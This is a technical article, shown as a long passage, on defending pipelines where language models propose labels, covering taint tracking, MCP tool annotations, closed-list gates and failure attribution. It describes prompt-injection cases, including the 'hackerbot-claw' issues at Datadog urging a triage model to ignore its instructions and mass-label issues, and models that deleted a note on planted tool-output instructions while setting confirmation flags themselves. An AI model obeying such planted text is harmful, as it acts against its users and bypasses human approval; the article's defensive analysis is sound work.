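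Nearly everything in the tracker starts with a customer's report, so a pipeline in which untrusted data could never become trusted would be of little use. The theory therefore includes an explicit step called endorsement, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes as allowing selected untrusted data to count as trusted for a defined purpose. An engineer at the invented company could test the exporter with and without change 8812, then endorse the cause label for the purpose of undoing that change. Her endorsement would not cover the report's other labels or other causes the same customer suggests.

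Untrusted data must also not influence whether a value is endorsed. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for describing agents, includes this condition in its rules. If untrusted data controls the decision to endorse a value, the endorsement runs but the value keeps its untrusted mark. The tracker breaks this condition when it skips human review because the model reported a confidence of 0.93, since the customer's text influenced that figure as well as the label.

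A forged approval can have the same effect. An "approved by" field is an attribution, and it can be false. In another experiment, Safin and colleagues replaced the reviewing agent with a compromised routine that approved everything. Without further checks, every unsafe task went ahead. When the final step required a signed token and checked the action against a separate policy, no unsafe task went ahead, even though the reviewer was still compromised.

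The researchers then gave the attacker the signing key and tested the two protections separately. The signature alone stopped nothing, since the attacker could sign his own approvals, while the policy alone stopped every unsafe action. The policy agreed with the researchers' own judgments on all 60 tasks, so the experiment can't show how well an incomplete policy would work. The result is still a good reason to look up whether an action is permitted instead of relying on a record of who approved it.

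### Applying the theory to agents

Taint tracking is difficult with language models because nobody can yet tell which parts of the input affected which parts of the output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that a system must therefore assume that every mark on the input applies to the whole output. After a few steps, nearly everything carries every mark, and the marks no longer distinguish anything. In the tracker, a single customer report makes all the model's labels untrusted, including those based only on the company's own records.

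Several designs keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. In the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans and calls tools without seeing untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The planning model receives a reference to the result, which it can pass along without reading the result itself.

Two designs from 2025 differ over whether the planner may read tool results. Kolluri and colleagues explain that in CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, the plan can't depend on what the tools return. FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, lets the planner inspect a result, but this marks its context as untrusted and restricts what it may do afterwards. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) records which sources influenced a value. An agent that has read an untrusted website may keep using tools, but the program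 raises an error if it tries to write to a destination that requires the user's level of trust.

Labelling fits the dual-LLM pattern unusually well. In Willison's original version, the planner can receive limited answers from the quarantined model, such as one category from a closed list. If the only permitted categories are "export", "permissions" and "login", a planted instruction can't pass through the category field to the next program. It can still make the model choose "export" when the right answer is "permissions", so the choice remains untrusted.

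These designs reduce what an agent can do unaided. Kolluri and colleagues cite drops of up to 30% in task completion on AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks for testing agents against prompt injection. They argue that the comparison with unprotected agents is unfair, because a company would normally have people approve an unprotected agent's important actions. They therefore count the approvals needed as well as the tasks completed.

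Their own agent, Prudentia, knows the security policy and plans around it. On AgentDojo it needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than FIDES, and when no interventions were allowed it completed up to 9% more tasks. It can ask a person to endorse data instead of approving each action. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, the person can endorse the email once rather than approve ten actions. But that person then has to vouch for the whole email, including an eleventh task that somebody else may have slipped in. The evaluation assumes that people approve the blocked actions on tasks the agent completes, so it measures how often the agent asks but doesn't test how well people answer.

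### Labels by which a system describes its own safety

Some agents rate the risk of their own actions. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has an optional security analyzer that adds a risk field to every action that isn't read-only. The model fills in the field as it generates the action, and the supplied analyzer returns that rating unchanged. The rating can be low, medium, high or unknown, and the default threshold for asking a person to confirm an action is a rating of high.

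This needs no extra call to a model, and it may well catch ordinary mistakes that the model rates as risky. But planted text can set the rating as easily as it can set the tracker's confidence score. A high rating can reasonably take effect at once because it adds a human check, but a low rating removes one, so by the argument above it needs support from outside the model.

Tools carry similar labels. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. Programs called servers offer the tools, and a server's author can annotate each tool with hints. MCP's maintainers (2026) described four of these hints in March.

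| Hint | Question it answers | Value assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | no |
| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something? | yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | no |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside systems? | yes |

By default, a tool without annotations counts as potentially destructive. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, named the 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol as the latest as of September. In that revision, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) states that clients, the applications that connect to servers, "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers".

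That wording leaves open what makes a server trusted. According to the maintainers, most clients trust a server because the user installed it. They also warn that a server can present a tool as read-only and then delete files, so they consider a read-only hint from an untrusted server useless for deciding whether to skip a confirmation. A destructive hint from the same server is safer to use, since a false one can at worst add an unnecessary confirmation.

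Trusting a server's owner doesn't make the annotation accurate either. Trofimov and Novikov collected the annotations on 98,291 tools from public MCP servers in July 2026. Three quarters of the tools had at least one hint, but one publisher accounted for 45% of the tools and set all four hints on each of them. Only 3.1% of tools had a meaningful annotation marking them as destructive. The presence of a hint is therefore weak evidence that anyone considered the tool's risks. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) covers the related problem of tools whose descriptions don't match their code, and recommends that clients disable or avoid a tool once it departs from its description.

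In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the code of 41 popular open-source applications and development kits to see how they use these hints. They found that 32 had no approval step by default for ordinary tool calls. VS Code normally asks for approval but skips that step for tools marked read-only. In 39 of the 41, marking a tool destructive changed nothing. Current practice can therefore reverse the asymmetry, with applications acting on a hint that removes scrutiny and ignoring one that would add it.

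Some servers instead require the caller to set a confirmation flag before a dangerous action. Yao and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to a tool's output that told the model to delete a note called "tax records 2025". Even when the added text did not mention the flag, models set it themselves and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts. No person had approved these deletions, so the flag showed only that the model had chosen to proceed.

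Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if applications asked a person about every tool except those annotated as read-only or non-destructive. They paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications, and 60.7% of the pairs ran without any enforced human approval. Under the stricter default, this would fall to 5.4%, and the remaining pairs would all involve destructive tools annotated as safe. However, the share of pairs in which the application asks about a harmless tool would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%, and people may start approving requests without reading them.

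## Checking the form of a label before anything uses it

In 2026 the monitoring company Datadog published a short worked example of how to check a label's form. The example runs on GitHub, a website where developers share code, and labels pull requests, which are proposed code changes. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, so a stranger may have written the title that determines the label.

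### Datadog's labelling workflow

*When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) offers a workflow as a model for other projects. The workflow starts when somebody opens or edits a pull request. Ordinary code copies the title into a file, handling it as a value and never as part of a script, so a command in the title can't run. This also keeps the title out of the model's instructions, which only direct it to read the file. The model is then less likely to mistake the title for an instruction, but it still could, since it has to read the title to choose a label.

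The model may read that one file and edit one other, where it must write only "new-feature", "bug-fix" or "documentation". The workflow gives it no tool for running commands or opening other files, so it can't follow a planted instruction to change the project's code.

Code then reads the first line of the model's file and compares it with the three permitted values. The whole line has to match, so "bug-fix, urgent" is rejected even though "bug-fix" is permitted. If the line contains anything else, or the model wrote nothing, the workflow fails closed, meaning that the run stops with an error. If the workflow defaulted to "documentation" instead, every garbled answer would become a plausible label.

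Only the last step receives the credential that can change labels. That step puts "kind/" in front of the accepted value and applies the resulting label. Because the model never has access to this credential, it can't skip the comparison and apply a label of its own.

The sample runs again when somebody edits the title, but its last step adds the new label without removing the old one. If an author changes "Fix blank PDFs" to "Document PDF export", the pull request can be labeled as both a bug fix and documentation, even though each run accepted exactly one category. If an item should have only one label of a given kind, the gate also has to check the item's existing labels.

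### An attempt on Datadog's issue triage

On 27 February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw, which claimed to be an AI agent, opened two issues in the Datadog Agent repository. A model reads each new issue there and proposes a team, a Slack channel, a confidence level and an explanation. Both issues contained text meant to make the model ignore its instructions and write values chosen by the attacker instead.

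The attacker asked for a plausible team name in one issue and a team named after himself in the other. In both, he asked for the same Slack help channel, a confidence of "high", and a story about himself in the explanation, where people on Slack would see it. He also wanted the model to put his own label on every open issue and to edit the file that records who is responsible for which code.

The model declined both times, but two refusals are weak evidence that it would decline again. A model that obeyed such text 30% of the time would still refuse twice in a row about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of success against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, and a 40.7% chance against the older Sonnet 4.5.

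The surrounding limits would have contained much of the damage, since Datadog's review found that even a successful attack could not have reached sensitive secrets, created pull requests or put code into the repository. A closed list of teams would have rejected the attacker's own name. It would have accepted the plausible name if Datadog has a team called that, and any list of confidence levels would have accepted "high". A list can't check the explanation, which is free text, so the safest course is to keep it out of automatic messages.

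The attacker also knew some of the defensive instructions in the model's prompt and told the model to disregard them. An attacker who reads the code that compares a value with a list can't get around the check in a similar way.

This attempt is easy to confuse with a successful attack by the same account on a different Datadog repository about two hours earlier. The earlier attack involved no model-proposed label. A workflow there pasted the names of changed files into a script, so the script ran any command contained in a file's name. The attacker used this to push a new branch with a harmless commit. Sun, in *Spotting CI/CD misconfigurations before the bots do*, treats the flaw as an ordinary misconfiguration that a scan can find before anyone merges the workflow. The flaw does explain why Datadog's labelling sample passes even an accepted category to the last step as a value instead of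 pasting it into the script.

### How much influence a closed list leaves

Whoever controls the choice from a list of *n* permitted values can convey at most

log₂ *n* bits per item,

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For Datadog's three categories that is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A free-text field of 500 characters could carry about 3,300 bits, assuming 95 possible characters in each position, which is plenty for a false explanation or an instruction to the next model.

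The limit applies to everything the model returns, so every field counts toward it. Suppose the invented tracker permits three categories, 12 teams and four severities. That makes 144 combinations, or 7.2 bits. A confidence score with two decimal places has 101 possible values and adds 6.7 bits, nearly as much as the other three fields together. Replacing the score with "high", "medium" and "low" reduces this to 1.6 bits. If each category belongs to one team, code can look up the team from the category, so the model doesn't need to propose a team.

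An attacker who can make the run fail has one more outcome to choose from, so three categories give four outcomes, or 2 bits. A failed run should send the report to a person. If it only leaves the report unlabelled, an attacker can hide a report by garbling its label.

However, an attacker can do a lot of harm with a few bits. The attacker in the earlier example, who reads other customers' files through PDF links, needs only one bit to change the label from "security" to "not security" and send the report to the wrong queue.

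### What happens without a list

Some teams let the model invent its labels, hoping for more detail than a fixed list allows. Johnston, Noei and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LabelMate* on 13,210 issue reports from 30 popular GitHub projects, using three small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters). They prompted the models for labels that other reports could share and gave examples of ones that were too specific.

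| Model | Unique labels | Share of them that came from a single report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 5,925 | 59.8% |
| Llama | 8,020 | 61.8% |
| Qwen | 7,552 | 63.9% |

Johnston and colleagues made these counts after converting everything to lower case and replacing hyphens and underscores with spaces. This merges "Feature-Request" with "feature request" but leaves "ui" and "user interface" as separate labels.

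A label that appears once can't group anything, and a routing script has no rule for it. If three customers of the invented company report the same fault, a model that makes up its own labels might produce "blank pdf", "empty export" and "missing pages". The monthly chart would then show three minor complaints instead of one growing problem.

The numbers probably overstate what a single company would see, because thirty unrelated projects cover more topics than one product, and the median project in the study already used 124 of its own labels. A larger model might also reuse labels more consistently. But the models disagreed even about the same report. Together they produced an average of 8.1 different labels per report, of which only 2.5 came from more than one model.

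A fixed list limits which labels a model can use, but the model can still choose the wrong one. When the same models chose from each project's own labels, they agreed poorly with the developers' choices, with F1 scores between 0.35 and 0.43. Showing a model only the labels from the most similar past reports raised the scores to between 0.50 and 0.55, and the best set-up, which also showed the past reports themselves, reached 0.60. This approach resembles the shortlist that helped in Gillespie and Perry's routing tests, and it has the same weakness, which is that the search can miss the right label.

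The developers' labels are also an imperfect standard. The lead author reviewed 67 reports and judged that in 24 of them, at least one model had described the problem in more technical detail than the developers had. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the developers' sparse labelling.

### Adding a category safely

As products change, a closed list will gradually stop fitting the reports unless it is updated. It is safer to hold the model's suggested values, merge synonyms, and have a person approve the result before adding it to the list than to let the model add values as it works.

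The model can suggest a new label by choosing "none of these" as the category and writing its proposed name in a separate field that no later step reads. Johnston and colleagues provide a usable way to merge such suggestions. They started with the 14,960 labels that the three models had proposed and discarded 8,788 that only one model had produced for only one report. Software sorted the remaining 6,172 into 529 groups by similarity of meaning and kept the most frequent label from each group. Two of the researchers then independently examined all 529, discussed their disagreements, and kept 275.

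The grouping could not have been fully automated. A looser setting put "regression", "quantization" and "image processing" in one group, while stricter settings separated "docs" from "documentation". Even the chosen setting merged "proposal" into "enhancement", although some teams would want to keep ideas under discussion apart from agreed improvements. The researchers also dropped names of particular tools, such as the database Redis, because they wanted a list that would suit many projects, though a company with one product might well keep them.

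Suppose that in one month, 40 reports to the invented tracker carry the suggested label "SSO", "single sign-on" or "SSO login". Software groups them, and an engineer reads a few of the reports and approves "single sign-on". She names the team that owns the label and decides what it may trigger before anyone adds it to the gate's list and the model's prompt. The count of 40 is a good reason to show her the suggestion, but not to approve the category automatically, since one outsider can send 40 reports.

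A project also needs a way to retire merged synonyms that were once on its list. GitHub's *Better label management on issues is generally available* (2026) announces an archive for labels no longer in use. An archived label disappears from the menu for new issues but stays on old ones, so later readers can still see how people classified them at the time.

### Parsing, schema validation and constrained decoding

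Three techniques can enforce the form of an answer. Parsing turns the model's text into named fields and fails if the text doesn't follow the agreed format. Schema validation then checks those fields against a description of what each may contain. Constrained decoding acts while the model is writing and prevents it from producing anything outside the format.

| Technique | When it acts | What it stops | What still passes |
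|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | after the answer | a chatty reply with no fields in it | a team that doesn't exist |
| Schema validation | after parsing | an unknown team, a missing field, a confidence of 7 | the wrong team from the list |
| Constrained decoding | during the answer | most of the same errors, before they occur | the wrong team, and a guess where the model would have declined |

The last entry follows from how constrained decoding works. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the others. If *A* is the set of permitted tokens, each token *t* in *A* gets the new probability

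*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) ÷ Σ *p*(*u*), summed over all *u* in *A*.

Suppose a customer writes only "it's broken again". Treating each answer as one token, the model might give "unclear" a probability of 90%, "export" 6%, "permissions" 3% and "login" 1%. If the list omits "unclear", the other three probabilities become 60%, 30% and 10%. The tracker then receives "export", apparently with a fair margin, although "unclear" originally had a probability of 90%.

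With schema validation alone, the model would probably have answered "unclear", and the gate would have rejected the answer and sent the report to a person. Constrained decoding removes both that visible failure and the information it carried. Adding "unclear" to the list of allowed labels solves the problem here, because the answer then keeps its 90% probability. Code should still validate the result, since a model can hit its length limit halfway through an answer.

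A pipeline that validates labels has to decide what to do after a rejection. Asking the model again is reasonable when the answer was missing a bracket. But if the model named a team that doesn't exist, it may not have found a suitable one on the list, and repeated retries will mostly lead it to pick one anyway. One retry followed by human review is a sensible limit.

Mandl and colleagues cite experiments by Dhage on whether such checks make repeated runs agree. Validating the output alone had mixed effects, but checking an agent's plan against a schema before it called any tools made most configurations fully reproducible. This helps an auditor who needs to rerun a case, though an agent can also reproduce the same mistake every time.

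### Why a required field can be meaningless

If the schema requires a cause for the blank PDFs and permits only this week's code changes, the model has to name one of them, even though nothing in the complaint points to any. Its answer, change 8812, passes every check on its form, and the tracker records an attribution that exists because the field was required. If the field is optional, however, needed information can go missing, as it did in the neuroimaging audit described in the next section.

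Requiring the model to explain its labels doesn't solve this. GitHub Agentic Workflows is a system for running agents on a project's code and issues. According to *Managing rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues*, a project can require a rationale and a confidence level for each label, and the workflow fails if the agent leaves them out. But a generic rationale such as "This label matches the content of the issue" would meet the rationale requirement for any issue.

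Code can catch obvious placeholder text. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that the same system refuses to post comments that consist only of text such as "test" or "test body", and returns an error so that the agent can submit the real comment. Presumably agents had been posting such comments. A rule like this only catches placeholders that somebody has already seen, and can't detect a fluent sentence with no content.

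The schema should therefore let the model decline to choose a label, and it helps to record why. In the tracker, "none of these" could mean the report is clear but no category fits, which sends the suggestion to the holding area for new categories. "Can't tell" could mean the report lacks information, so the next step is to ask the customer. A missing value means something went wrong in the pipeline, and the run should stop. If the tracker stores all three as an empty field, nobody can tell whether the list lacks a category, the report lacks information, or the pipeline failed.

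An outsider can also steer a model to answer "none of these", so the pipeline should send every report with that answer to a person instead of closing it automatically.

GitHub similarly lets agents report that no action was needed or that data was missing, whatever else the project allows them to do. Datadog's sample has no such value. A pull request that only updates a third-party library fits none of its three categories well, so the model must either choose a poor fit or output something that stops the run. That is tolerable for a label that only describes a pull request, but it would be a poor design for a label used to page an engineer.

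### GitHub's limits on the labels an agent may add

An agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows can't change labels itself. It submits a request, and a separate job, which has write permission, checks the request and carries it out. As of November 2026, GitHub applies these rules to requests to add labels.

| Rule | Default setting |
|---|---|
| Labels that don't exist in the repository | rejected |
| List of allowed labels | none, so any existing label is acceptable |
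| List of blocked labels | none |
| Requests per run | at most 5 |
| Labels per request | at most 10, and a longer request adds none of them |
| Issues the agent may label | only the one that started the run |

These defaults would have stopped the mass labelling the attacker wanted at Datadog, because his label didn't exist and the agent could have labelled only one issue. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, requires the job to take the issue number from the event that started the run and ignore any number the agent supplies.

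By default, the job accepts any label that already exists in the repository. That may allow too much, because some labels start other automation. GitHub's documentation gives the example of labels beginning with "~", which projects often use to trigger workflows. A project can block that pattern, and the job checks blocked labels before allowed ones, so it rejects a label that matches both. GitHub suggests blocking for repositories with too many labels to list. But a blocked list stops only the labels that somebody thought of, so a short list of allowed labels is safer wherever a project can maintain one.

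Two of the options are riskier when combined. The allowed list accepts patterns such as "team-*", which matches any label starting with "team-", and a separate setting creates missing labels automatically. With both in use, an agent could create and apply "team-anything" without the approval that a new category should need.

Removing labels has its own settings. If a project lets an agent remove labels without specifying an allowed list, the agent can remove any label, up to three per run by default. Taking "security" off an issue reduces scrutiny, so by the previous section's argument, removing labels needs tighter limits than adding them. A project can block the removal of particular labels.

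In July, GitHub (2026) added a preview feature in which agents rate their confidence in each change as high, medium or low. At the default level, only high-confidence changes apply automatically and the others wait for a person, according to GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues*. The agent supplies the rating, and the attacker at Datadog asked for "high". GitHub calls approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can apply its changes directly. It advises projects to control what an agent may do through permissions.

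The specification acknowledges that an agent may still produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content" despite these limits, and it recommends monitoring and periodic review. GitHub accepts that risk for routine sorting in its own project. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes a workflow that labels the project's issues several times a day, giving a confidence level and a rationale for each label, with "no human in the loop". Other automation can therefore read a wrong label before any person does.

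## Checking a label or attribution against independent evidence

The blank PDF report passed every format check, but its category and team were both wrong. To catch such errors, the gate needs independent evidence, which is information that bears on a label but comes from neither the model nor whoever wrote the labelled item. The company's record of who can read which files is independent evidence, but the customer's complaint is not, and neither is the model's explanation, because the model derived it from the complaint.

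The check has three steps. Ordinary code extracts facts from the company's records and gives each one a number. The model reads the report and the facts, proposes a label, and cites the facts it relied on. The gate then looks up the cited facts and accepts the label only if they meet a condition somebody wrote for that label in advance.

### One report through the check

For the blank PDF report, the invented tracker's code extracts four facts.

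| No. | Fact | Where the code found it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer describes blank PDFs since Tuesday | the report itself |
| 2 | Change 8812 to the exporter went live on Tuesday at 09:10 | deployment record |
| 3 | The exporter has since finished 14 jobs for this account without an error | exporter log |
| 4 | The account lost read access to the files on Monday at 18:04 | permissions database |

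The gate holds a condition for each label.

| Proposed label | Decisive fact that the gate requires |
|---|---|
| Category "export" | the exporter produced a wrong page from a file it could open |
| Category "permissions" | the account had no access to the file at the time of the export |
| Cause "change 8812" | the fault appears with the change and disappears without it |

The model proposes "export" and "change 8812", citing facts 1 and 2. The gate rejects both labels because neither has the decisive fact it needs. Fact 1 is the customer's own report, and fact 2 shows only that the change went live around the time the trouble began. A gate that checked only whether the cited facts exist would have accepted both labels. On its one retry, the model proposes "permissions" and cites fact 4. Code confirms that the account had no access during the exports, so the gate commits the category. The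 cause field stays empty because nobody has tested a cause.

In its first attempt, the model ignored fact 4, which counted against its answer. The gate should therefore check the label against every extracted fact, including those the model doesn't cite, and block the label if any fact contradicts it. The code should also extract the same facts for every report of a given kind, because a model that chooses what to look up can skip records that count against its label.

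Company records can also contain text written by outsiders, such as the account name that the attacker in the earlier example planted in the access logs. Extracting only dates, identification numbers and yes-or-no values keeps most of this text out of the facts.

Somebody has to write a condition for checking each label, which takes work and is sometimes impossible. For example, no record can show whether a display tag is apt. A label that can't be checked against evidence can still be useful, but it shouldn't trigger any action with serious consequences.

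### An audit of two neuroimaging datasets

In October 2026, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues reported on a pipeline of this kind that they had built and audited. It matches columns between two brain-imaging datasets, COBRE and FBIRN, which different groups collected from people with schizophrenia and healthy volunteers. The column names are short and often undocumented. One column, "Dx", holds diagnosis codes, with no record of whether 0 or 1 means schizophrenia. Another holds drug doses with no verified unit. A model can easily suggest a plausible meaning for either column that nothing in the files supports.

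Code reads the files and extracts facts such as names, value ranges and dictionary entries, without interpreting undocumented codes. A language model then arranges these facts on a fixed form. The agent uses the form to propose a label, cites its evidence, lists what remains unresolved, and chooses whether to accept, recover, abstain or escalate. A gate blocks the label if decisive evidence is missing or contradictory. This design relies on the model copying the facts onto the form faithfully. The tracker can avoid that assumption by having code fill in the table.

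The main test used 230 decisions about real files, columns, values and identities. Each came with a proposal from an earlier step, which the agent had to check. Two small open models, Gemma4 and Qwen3, made every decision twice, once without seeing the proposal and once with it shown.

| Share of the 230 cases | Gemma4, hidden | Gemma4, shown | Qwen3, hidden | Qwen3, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
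| Label agrees with the reference | 0.857 | 0.870 | 0.600 | 0.726 |
| Action agrees with the reference | 0.409 | 0.830 | 0.265 | 0.374 |
| Both agree | 0.387 | 0.765 | 0.230 | 0.296 |
| Model tries to commit without sufficient evidence | 0.378 | 0.191 | 0.200 | 0.352 |
| Model commits to an answer | 0.726 | 0.917 | 0.409 | 0.617 |

Showing Gemma4 the proposal raised its label agreement by only 1.3 percentage points, but its choice of action went from mostly wrong to being right in five cases out of six. A team that tracked only label agreement would have concluded that showing the proposal hardly mattered. Even the small gain is misleading, because Gemma4 also committed to more answers. Among the cases it committed to, label agreement fell from 93% (156 of 167) to 90% (190 of 211).

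Qwen3's results would have misled the same team in the opposite direction. Its label agreement rose by almost 13 points, but its unsafe rate, the share of cases in which it proposed committing something the evidence did not justify, also rose from 20% to 35%. The unsafe rates describe the models' proposals before the gate, so they count attempts that the gate should refuse, not errors that reached the data.

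Part of Gemma4's improvement follows from the design of the test, because a model can't try to correct a proposal it hasn't seen. In 66 cases, Gemma4 had the right label in both runs and the earlier proposal contradicted that label. Gemma4 attempted a recovery in none of these cases when the proposal was hidden and in 63 when it was shown. The researchers treat the result with the proposal hidden as a check on their instruments, not as a finding.

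A third run required one more field, a yes or no for whether the earlier proposal matched the model's own label. Every response from both models parsed correctly, but the new field was missing from 23 of Gemma4's responses (10%) and 77 of Qwen3's (33%). The label itself was missing from 13 of Gemma4's and 45 of Qwen3's. The gate sends a missing answer to review instead of treating it as "no". Adding the field also changed the models' other answers. Gemma4's action agreement dropped from 0.830 to 0.726, while Qwen3's rose from 0.374 to 0.430. A team that adds a field to its schema should therefore measure its labels again.

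The researchers set the reference labels themselves and used code to expand them under fixed rules, so the scores measure consistency with those rules, not the rate of correct answers. A rule-based program scored 0.952 on labels and 0.983 on actions, partly because its rules and the reference labels come from the same source. The 230 decisions come from only 88 underlying items, and each model ran once per condition.

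The researchers observed the gate intervene only once on real data. It rejected Gemma4's reading of the diagnosis column in COBRE because decisive evidence was missing, which left all 157 rows without a usable diagnosis. The rejected reading matched the diagnosis in operational use on every row, so the intervention corrected no errors.

The refusal was still reasonable. As a control, the researchers swapped every diagnosis and retrained the program that predicts diagnoses from brain scans. Its accuracy score did not change, so the score would not have revealed a reversed column. Someone who knows the dataset could tell in a minute whether the column was reversed, which is a good reason to send a blocked label to a person quickly. Less reassuringly, the gate passed Qwen3's proposal for the same column, so its decision apparently still depended on how the model presented the proposal.

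A correct label can also be attached to the wrong item. When the researchers shuffled half the rows linking patient records to scans, the prediction program lost 57% of its advantage over chance on COBRE and 81% on FBIRN. Every label was still valid, and neither label agreement nor the parsing rate detects this kind of error. The tracker can prevent it by storing the report's number with each label and comparing the numbers before committing anything.

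### Changing the evidence to see whether the label changes

A model might propose the right label without using the evidence. Suppose the tracker's model has learned that complaints about blank PDFs are usually permission problems. It would label this report correctly without reading the permissions database, and it would give the same label to a report from the next customer, whose access is fine.

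The changed-evidence test detects this by asking the same question twice. The tester takes a report with a known answer, changes one decisive fact, and leaves everything else alone. For the blank PDF report, she could restore the account's access in a copy of the permissions record and add a test showing that the exporter fails on a file it can open. The right category is then "export". The score is

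number of pairs answered correctly both before and after the change ÷ number of pairs.

A system that repeats its old answer always scores zero on the pairs, because the change in each pair alters the correct answer and the system must get one of the two cases wrong. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues confirmed this with a program that only repeated its first answer. It got every original case right but scored zero on the pairs, so a test on the original cases alone would have missed the failure.

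Their gate answered 55 of 58 pairs correctly, a score of 0.948. In the other three, it got the original case wrong and the changed case right. These pairs count as failures because both answers must be right, even though the gate responded properly to the new evidence. Reporting accuracy on the original cases beside the score would let readers distinguish a system that ignores evidence from one that started with a mistake.

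The researchers ran this test only on the gate, using synthetic cases. The result shows that the test works, but not whether the labels from Gemma4 or Qwen3 depend on the evidence. A team could run the test on its own model with a few dozen resolved reports. It should include some changes that ought not to affect the label, such as a new customer name, because a model that changes its label after any edit isn't basing it on the evidence.

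### Testing a cause by running the case again

The strongest check on an attributed cause is to change the suspected component and run the case again. An engineer at the invented company sets up a test copy of the system and confirms that the blank page appears there. She then removes change 8812, keeps everything else the same, and repeats the export. The page is still blank, so the change isn't the cause. When she restores the account's access instead, the page prints.

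Intermittent faults need more test runs. If a fault appears in one export out of five, a single clean export after removing a change is weak evidence that the change caused the fault, because 80% of exports would be clean anyway. Fourteen clean exports in a row would happen by luck only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044). The engineer should also check that the feature still works, because removing a change can hide a fault by disabling the part of the program that showed it.

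Researchers have built the same idea into a test for systems in which several AI agents work together. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a benchmark called Who&When. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, let *τ* be the original run, and let *τ′* be the same run with the action at step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from it. The error at step *t* is decisive if

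*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ′*) = 0.

If several steps meet this condition, the earliest one counts. The benchmark has 184 failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent 84 hours in total reading the logs to identify the responsible agent and step, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers.

In 2025, the best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, and another method found the right step in 14.2%. A model asked to read the whole log at once found the right step less often than random guessing did. Later systems do much better.

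*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces how each step uses the results of earlier ones. In one example, a web agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, an assistant overlooks a film in it at step 16, and the answer at step 19 is five films instead of six. Because the table contained the missing film, the system attributes the error to step 16. *FALAT* (2026) also searches along such dependencies. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small model together with the software around it.

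| System | Test cases | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best methods of 2025 | Who&When, average of both parts | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, both parts pooled | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| *FALAT* | Who&When, hand-crafted system only | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| Su and colleagues | Who&When, hand-crafted system only | 68.4% | 29.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 text cases from Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

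The developers reported these figures themselves. The hand-crafted system is mature and has logs of up to 130 steps, so it is probably the closest to what a company would run. On those logs, even the best of these attribution systems miss the exact step about seven times in ten.

The high scores in the last row come from much easier cases. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 runs with deliberately inserted errors, according to *CatchBench* (2026). When Su and colleagues asked the model Qwen3.8-Max to find the faulty step without any special system, it succeeded in 72.4% of the Pro cases but only 12.1% of those from the hand-crafted system. A team that tests its attribution tool on inserted errors should expect it to do far worse on natural ones.

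A system can also score well without reading anything. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed failed runs of simulated airline and shop assistants to find the step after which success became impossible. Replay confirmed such a step in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent stopped while the goal was still achievable. By convention, the label for these failures goes on the point where the agent stopped, which is usually near the end, so a rule that always picks the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. The same rule did little better than chance on the failures that replay could confirm, so they recommend reporting how far a method beats this rule.

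Some faults recorded in the tracker won't have been caused by a code change either. If exports stop because nobody renewed a certificate, removing code changes one by one won't fix the problem. The cause field therefore needs a value for "no tested change explains this".

All these attribution systems produce model-proposed labels. Deng and colleagues have a model judge whether correcting a step would have saved the run, but nobody reruns it with the correction. The judgment is still useful for choosing what to test. Suppose 40 changes went live this week and one of them broke the exporter, which has stayed broken since. An engineer can find that change in at most six runs by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining changes. Checking a single suggested change takes two runs, one just before the change and one just after. A correct suggestion therefore saves up to four runs and a wrong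 one adds two, so suggestions can reduce the average number of runs if they are right more than a third of the time.

Unconfirmed causes may also be good enough for statistics. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods identified which agent in the hand-crafted system made decisive errors most often, even though they got most individual steps wrong. The tracker could count suspected causes in a monthly chart, as long as the chart labels them as suspected.

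### Finding a source and testing whether it supports the claim

Suppose the model labels a report "known fault" and cites help article 212 as its source. The gate should fetch the article by number from the company's own library, since a link in the report could point to any page. If the model quotes the article, code can search it for the exact words. These checks catch invented articles and quotations and take little computation.

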